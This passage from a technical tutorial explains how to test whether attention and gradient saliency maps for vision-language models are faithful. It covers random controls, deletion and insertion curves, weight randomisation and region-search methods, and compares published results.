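Suppose we remove the patches in the top 10% of a map and the probability of "red" falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If removing a random 10% lowers it to 0.62, the fall to 0.60 is weak evidence that the map is faithful. We therefore repeat the test with, say, 99 random maps. If three of them lower the probability at least as much as the real map, a map with no information would do this well about (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 4% of the time.

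The control should match the real map in everything except location. Scattered random patches are a poor match for a map with one compact bright area, because they damage the image in a different way. Shifting or rotating the real map keeps its shape. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, uses control boxes in the same way. It compares how much a heat map overlaps the labelled box on a chest X-ray with how much it overlaps a shifted box, a random box far away and a box of random size. A map that is bright in the middle of every X-ray may overlap the labelled box well, but it will often overlap the shifted box just as well.

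If a map beats such controls, its score doesn't come only from its size, shape or usual position, but this doesn't show that the model used the marked patches.

### Repeat runs and harmless changes

Two runs on the same input with dropout off should give nearly the same map. If the ranking of patches changes between runs, the cause is rounding or random noise in the model, and we need to use higher precision or average the maps over several runs.

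The next step is to change the image in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the slight blur and tint that Song and colleagues used. Shifting the whole photograph by the width of one visual token is also useful, because the bright area should move with the bus. A bright spot that stays in the same grid cell probably comes from the position rather than the content.

A map's stability doesn't establish whether it is faithful. A model that can read the colour from either side of the bus may switch between them, and a faithful map would then change too. A filter that outlines every edge in a photograph gives very stable maps without using the model.

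### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a map depends on what the classifier has learned. The test replaces a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and recomputes the map at each stage. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, stayed almost the same even after the later layers were randomized.

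To run this test on a vision-language model, we keep the image, the question and the explained answer token fixed, even though the randomised model would no longer produce that token. We then measure the rank correlation between the old and new maps. If we randomise only the language model, the projected embeddings don't change, so gradient times activation may keep some of its pattern because tokens with long vectors can stay bright whatever their gradients are.

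Randomising a model's weights and checking whether a map changes rules out maps that don't depend on what the model has learned. For example, if we randomise layers 18 and above, the answer turns into nonsense, but an attention map from layer 17 can't change, so it contains no information about what the later layers do with the image. The test is easy to pass, because any map that is sensitive to the weights will change, whether or not it marks the right patches.

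### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes patches in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the answer after each step. Suppose the model answers "red" with a probability of 0.80, and we remove a quarter of the patches at a time:

| Patches removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
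| Random order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lowest scores first | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. For each step, we multiply its width by the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.80+0.40}{2}+\frac{0.40+0.20}{2}+\frac{0.20+0.12}{2}+\frac{0.12+0.10}{2}\right) \approx 0.29$$

The area is 0.50 for the random order and 0.65 for the reversed order. A small area means the probability fell early, so here the map did better than chance.

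An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area is better. If both tests use the same filler for missing patches, insertion produces the same images as deleting the lowest-scoring patches first, in reverse order. The insertion area in our example is therefore also 0.65.

For a random ranking, the insertion and deletion areas are equal on average, so their difference should be close to zero. If a published result lacks a random control, we can compare its difference with zero as a quick check. The map in our example has a difference of 0.36.

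These curves can rule out a map whose top patches matter no more than the rest, but they can't confirm each patch's importance separately, because every point on the curve comes from removing many patches at once.

### Removal inside the model

Covering pixels makes the vision encoder recompute all its vectors. We can also leave the encoder's output alone and intervene in the language model:

| Removal | Effect inside the model | Claim it tests |
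|---|---|---|
| Covering the pixels | Changes the patch's vector and, through the encoder, others too | The answer depends on this part of the photograph |
| Replacing the token with an average vector | Takes away its specific content but keeps its place | The language model uses what this token holds |
| Masking attention to the token | Moves its attention weight to other tokens | The answer would change if other positions could not read the token |
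| Setting its value vector to zero | Keeps its attention weight but removes the content | The content copied from this token affects the answer |

Zeroing and masking the brightest token had opposite effects in the earlier one-head example, so a map can pass the test with one removal method and fail it with another.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) masks attention to a region from every position, in every layer and head. Before the mask applies, the encoder may already have copied information about the region into other visual tokens, which the model can still read. The measured effect can then be too small, as it may have been in Fast-WAM's erasure test. It helps to also run a test that removes the region's pixels, because this stops the encoder from spreading the information.

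### Images with known evidence

We can also alter the photograph so that we know part of the true explanation. Suppose the answer changes from "red" to "blue" when we paint the red bus blue and leave every other pixel unchanged. The bus pixels must have caused the change. If a map for the margin between "red" and "blue" is dark on the bus, it has missed evidence that the model used. As a control, we can repaint the church in the background and check that the answer stays the same.

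*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) builds a test set, MedGround-Bench, from chest X-rays on which experts have marked findings. Each finding is turned into a yes-or-no question, and an image-editing model alters the marked region. The test set keeps only examples where the edit confirms that the region drives the vision-language model's prediction. This makes the region a better-justified reference for judging maps than an expert's box alone.

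This selection keeps the cases in which the model uses the region a doctor would use, so a method that just marks visible abnormalities could do well. Tests on these cases can't show whether a map would reveal a shortcut, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. We need models with a planted shortcut to test that, like the classifiers in the backdoor benchmark, which respond to a trigger at a known place.

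### How a removal test can mislead

Removing patches produces images unlike those in the model's training data. Hundreds of small grey squares scattered over a photograph may disrupt the encoder wherever they fall, so a speckled map can get a good deletion score by damaging the whole image. Repeating the test with blur, average colour and a realistic fill shows how much the result depends on the filler. The choice of filler greatly affected the results for the robot model that Qiu and colleagues tested.

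Neighbouring patches often carry the same information, so the model can still identify the bus as red after we delete every second patch on it. A smooth map that covers the whole bus will therefore get a better deletion score than a speckled one, even if both put half their total score on the bus. Smoothing a map can improve its deletion score without adding any information about the model. To avoid this, we can divide the image into regions and give each region one score from every map, as Kang and colleagues do.

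The model may also answer correctly without the image. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.70 for a blank photograph and 0.80 for the real one, the curve can't fall much below 0.70, even with the best map. This can happen with medical questions too, as the title of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) states. We should run the blank image first and set aside questions for which the answer barely changes. Rescaling the curve so that the blank image counts as 0 and the full image as 1 makes questions comparable, but it magnifies noise when the two original probabilities are close.

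Finally, the test has to match the claim made about the map. A gradient norm predicts the effect of small changes of a fixed length, so the matching test adds small random vectors of equal length to different tokens and compares the changes in the objective. A gradient map can pass this test and still fail a deletion test, for example because of saturation. Failing the deletion test would show that the map is a poor guide to the effect of removing tokens, but it wouldn't show that the gradient is wrong.

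### Attention against gradients in current models

Bousselham and colleagues tested their method DEX-AR by replacing up to 90% of an image's pixels with an average colour. After each step, they measured the *perplexity* of the reference answer, which is 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as the answer becomes less likely. They divided it by its value for the intact image and took the area under the curve. A larger area is better, and an area of 0.90 means that removing pixels had no effect. Their version of Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations at the visual hidden states of one layer and sets negative values to zero, so it is close to the gradient maps in this reference.

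*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) multiplies attention by its positive gradients and gives more weight to later layers and confident words. Shen measured how the log-likelihood of the model's own answer fell as patches were removed, and rescaled it between its values for a blurred image and the intact one.

Kang and colleagues studied models that write long chains of reasoning. They scored each map by the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of removing regions. Their own method, VSTREAM, predicts these effects from attention weights with a linear formula that has one learned coefficient per head.

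*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compare gradient-based maps with methods that search for important regions by removing them. Both papers use captions for COCO photographs. For both papers, the gradient column shows iGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a mask over the image.

| Study | Model and data | Metric | Attention | Gradient | Attention with gradient | Own method |
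|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousselham and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | Perplexity area, higher is better | 2.17 | 1.43 | 1.94 | **2.31** |
| | BakLLaVA, ImageNet | Same | 11.47 | 7.49 | 12.60 | **18.10** |
| | PaliGemma, ImageNet | Same | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.74 | **2.71** |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, VQA-HAT | Deletion area up to 30%, lower is better | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.719 | **0.617** |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, five kinds of task | Rank correlation, higher is better | 0.40 | 0.64 | | **0.72** |
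| | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, same tasks | Same | 0.41 | 0.63 | | **0.70** |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO captions | Deletion area, lower is better | | 0.507 | | **0.460** |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO captions | Same | | 0.522 | | **0.447** |

Gradient maps did much better than raw attention maps in Kang and colleagues' tests, but worse in Shen's test and on two of Bousselham and colleagues' three models, so we can't say that either kind is more faithful in general. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result. Kang and colleagues took gradients at the pixels and averaged them over whole regions, while Bousselham and colleagues used hidden states and ranked individual pixels. Shen's Grad-CAM uses the final layer, where visual tokens have at most one short path left to the answer, so its poor result is weak evidence about gradients at the projected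 embeddings.

The researchers who ran each test also proposed the method in the last column, and *PhaseWin* shares two authors with the work of Chen and colleagues, so none of these results is an independent comparison. VSTREAM has a particular advantage because it learns from 2,000 training examples of the same kind of removal effects that the test measures. Its success still shows that attention weights contain a lot of information about removal effects. A plain average over all heads, which scored 0.40, discards most of that information.

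### Reading the numbers with a control in mind

Kang and colleagues included a random map, which scored 0.31, although random scores should on average have no rank correlation with anything. This may be because the evaluation removes different numbers of regions at once, and removing more regions tends to increase both the sum of their random scores and the real effect. If so, attention's 0.40 is only a little better than counting regions. In a simpler test, removing the five top-scoring regions lowered the log-probability of the text by 0.10 for the random map, 0.29 for attention and 0.76 for gradients. These drops multiply the probability by 0.90, 0.75 and 0.47, respectively.

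The other gradient scores look weaker when we compare insertion with deletion. In Gu and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the plain gradient map had an insertion area of 0.528 and a deletion area of 0.525. LLaVA-CAM, an adaptation of Grad-CAM, had 0.534 and 0.536. If both tests used the same filler, as the paper's definitions suggest, a random ranking would also give nearly equal insertion and deletion areas.

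Part of the problem may be that these scores cover several caption words at once. When Chen and colleagues explained single object words instead of whole captions, the gap between insertion and deletion scores for iGOS++ grew from 0.05 to 0.13 on the same model. LLaVA-CAM still did worse than a random ranking would, scoring 0.42 for insertion and 0.48 for deletion.

Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first exposes another weak result. In Bousselham and colleagues' test with BakLLaVA, the attention map separated important from unimportant pixels much better than Integrated Gradients did. Integrated Gradients scored higher when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first (13.50, against 11.47 for attention), but removing its lowest-ranked pixels first did nearly as much damage (12.77, against 4.36 for attention).

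The same study also shows that a test can reveal little when the model barely needs the image. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, all the maps for LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.88 and 0.93, close to the 0.90 expected if removing pixels had no effect. For attention, removing the highest-scored pixels first gave 0.88 and removing the lowest-scored first gave 0.89. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between these scores are too small to justify choosing one method over another.

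*Attention Without Grounding* combined three tests on chest X-rays: overlap with the control boxes, agreement with radiologists' outlines, and the effect of covering each of 256 patches in turn. Every vision-language model failed at least one test. Image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so the tests are not impossibly strict. The failures could mean either that the heat maps misdescribed the models or that the models relied on the wrong areas. Of the three tests, only covering patches can distinguish these explanations, because it directly measures the effect on the model.

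### Agreement with people is a different result

Shen also compared maps with human attention, using VQA-HAT, a set of heat maps from people who answered questions about photographs. One measure is the rank correlation between the model's map and the human map. The other, *normalised scanpath saliency* (NSS), is the number of standard deviations by which the model's map exceeds its own average where human attention was highest.

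| Map | Rank correlation with people | NSS | Deletion area up to 5% | Deletion area up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.904 | 0.723 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 | 0.945 | 0.782 |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 | 0.979 | 0.896 |
| Same method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 | 0.937 | 0.719 |
| GLIMPSE | **0.250** | **1.014** | 0.855 | 0.617 |
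| Human attention | | | **0.852** | **0.589** |

A map that agrees better with human maps doesn't always score better in a deletion test. When restricted to the last 12 layers, the method of Chefer and colleagues agrees with human maps much better than raw attention does, but its deletion scores are about the same as raw attention's at 30% and worse at 5%. Two quite different maps can also do almost equally well in a deletion test. GLIMPSE and the human maps have almost the same deletion area at 5%, but their rank correlation is only 0.25.

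The human maps had the best deletion scores, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. This could mean the model uses much the same evidence as people. It could also be partly because people mark whole objects, so deleting the marked patches leaves fewer neighbouring patches with the same information. Shen chose GLIMPSE's settings for their performance and reports their effect on the human-attention scores, so its lead on those scores is probably somewhat inflated.

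Bousselham and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. On LLaVA-1.5, their Grad-CAM overlapped labelled objects better than attention did (28.9% against 19.1%), but it did worse than attention when they removed pixels. The two tests used different photographs, so this is only a rough comparison.

A map can be faithful even when it highlights different regions from the ones people look at. When Shen asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, people looked at the player, while the GLIMPSE map marked the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered clay. The surface is a good reason for that answer, but confirming that the model used it would require covering the surface and checking whether the answer changes.

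Maps for wrong answers need the same check. When the model called a men's toilet unisex, the map was bright on the sinks and dark on the urinal. Shen attributes this to a bias towards common objects, which is plausible, but we would first want to see whether covering the sinks changes the answer. Kang and colleagues found that maps can be least reliable when the answer is wrong. VSTREAM was trained only on examples from correct answers, and when a chain of reasoning led to a wrong one, its predictions of removal effects started to get worse about a fifth of the way through.

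### Measuring removals directly

If the model is small enough or the question important enough, we can skip the prediction and measure what removal does. EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides an image into about 64 regions and searches for a good order. It gives a set of regions $S$ the score

$$F(S) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{only } S) + 1 - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all except } S)$$

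The first term is high if the regions are enough for the model to produce the answer, and the rest is high if the model can't produce it without them. The search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, until every region is ranked.

Suppose that in the earlier photograph with two red buses, the probability of "red" is 0.9 if at least one bus is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either bus alone has no effect, so a test that removes one region at a time gives both a score of zero. In EAGLE, the score with no regions selected is $F = 0.1 + 1 - 0.9 = 0.2$. It rises to $0.9 + 1 - 0.9 = 1.0$ with one bus and $0.9 + 1 - 0.1 = 1.8$ with both. Each bus therefore adds 0.8, while the church adds nothing.

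The search can still fail. If the answer is a number that appears on two signs, and on each sign it is split across two regions, no single region changes either probability, so all four regions look useless at the first step. Gu and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, this kind of score doesn't meet the condition behind the best-known guarantee for step-by-step search. They derive other guarantees from assumptions about how evidence accumulates.

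With 64 regions, such a search tries 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets. It runs the model twice for each set, once with only those regions and once without them, which makes 4,160 runs in all. Gu and colleagues counted an average of 4,169 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Their method, PhaseWin, reduced this to 1,413, while the insertion area fell only from 0.641 to 0.635. PhaseWin scores every remaining region once, accepts the best, sets aside regions with much smaller gains and rescores only a few promising ones before the next full scan. Neither method needs a backward pass, so they use less memory than gradient methods. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE used 17.7 GB, compared with 96.9 GB for iGOS++.

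These methods can be expected to score well on insertion and deletion, because their search optimises nearly the same quantities. An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how strong this effect is. When they left out the part of the score for regions the model can't do without, the deletion area rose from 0.460 to 0.525, slightly worse than the 0.507 of iGOS++. A fairer final evaluation would use a different filler, or apply the masking inside the language model.

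Chen and colleagues also applied the search to errors about whether an object was present, looking for regions whose removal would make the correct answer more likely. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing at most 10% of the regions corrected 73.9% of the errors, compared with 35.4% for LLaVA-CAM. In one case, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, and removing the head of the fork corrected the answer. The method requires the correct answer in advance. The comparison also lacks a random control, which matters because removing almost anything may change a close yes-or-no answer.

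A reasonable test for everyday use is to remove the five or ten brightest regions of a gradient or attention map, individually and in pairs, and compare the effects with those of removing random regions. With five regions, this takes only 15 runs, plus the controls. A full search is worth the time when the effects don't match the map.

### Common symptoms

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
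| The map is empty | The gradient comes from the output of the last layer; the model is nearly certain; a 16-bit softmax rounds to 1; part of the network is saturated | Look at the total before normalising; read an earlier layer; use 32-bit precision and a margin; remove a large region to see whether the answer changes |
| Bright specks along the border or in plain areas | Attention sinks; bars that the software adds to make the image square; the wrong number of columns in the grid | Average the maps of many images and see whether the specks stay; compare them with vector lengths; mask those tokens and see whether the answer changes |
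| The same map for every question | The map comes from the vision encoder; sinks dominate it; the objective is a generic first word such as "The"; the model ignores the image | Choose a token that differs between the answers; compare with a neutral prompt; run the questions with a blank image; randomise the weights |
| The right object under a wrong answer | The model found the object but misread it; the answer comes from the language prior; the object is evidence for the wrong answer; the objective was the correct answer, not the one the model gave | Cover the object and see whether the wrong answer becomes less likely; map the margin between the two answers; add an enlarged crop; try a blank image |
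| Insertion and deletion areas are nearly equal | The ranking is close to random; the target mixes many words; the model barely needs the image | Run random maps; explain one content word; keep only questions that need the image |
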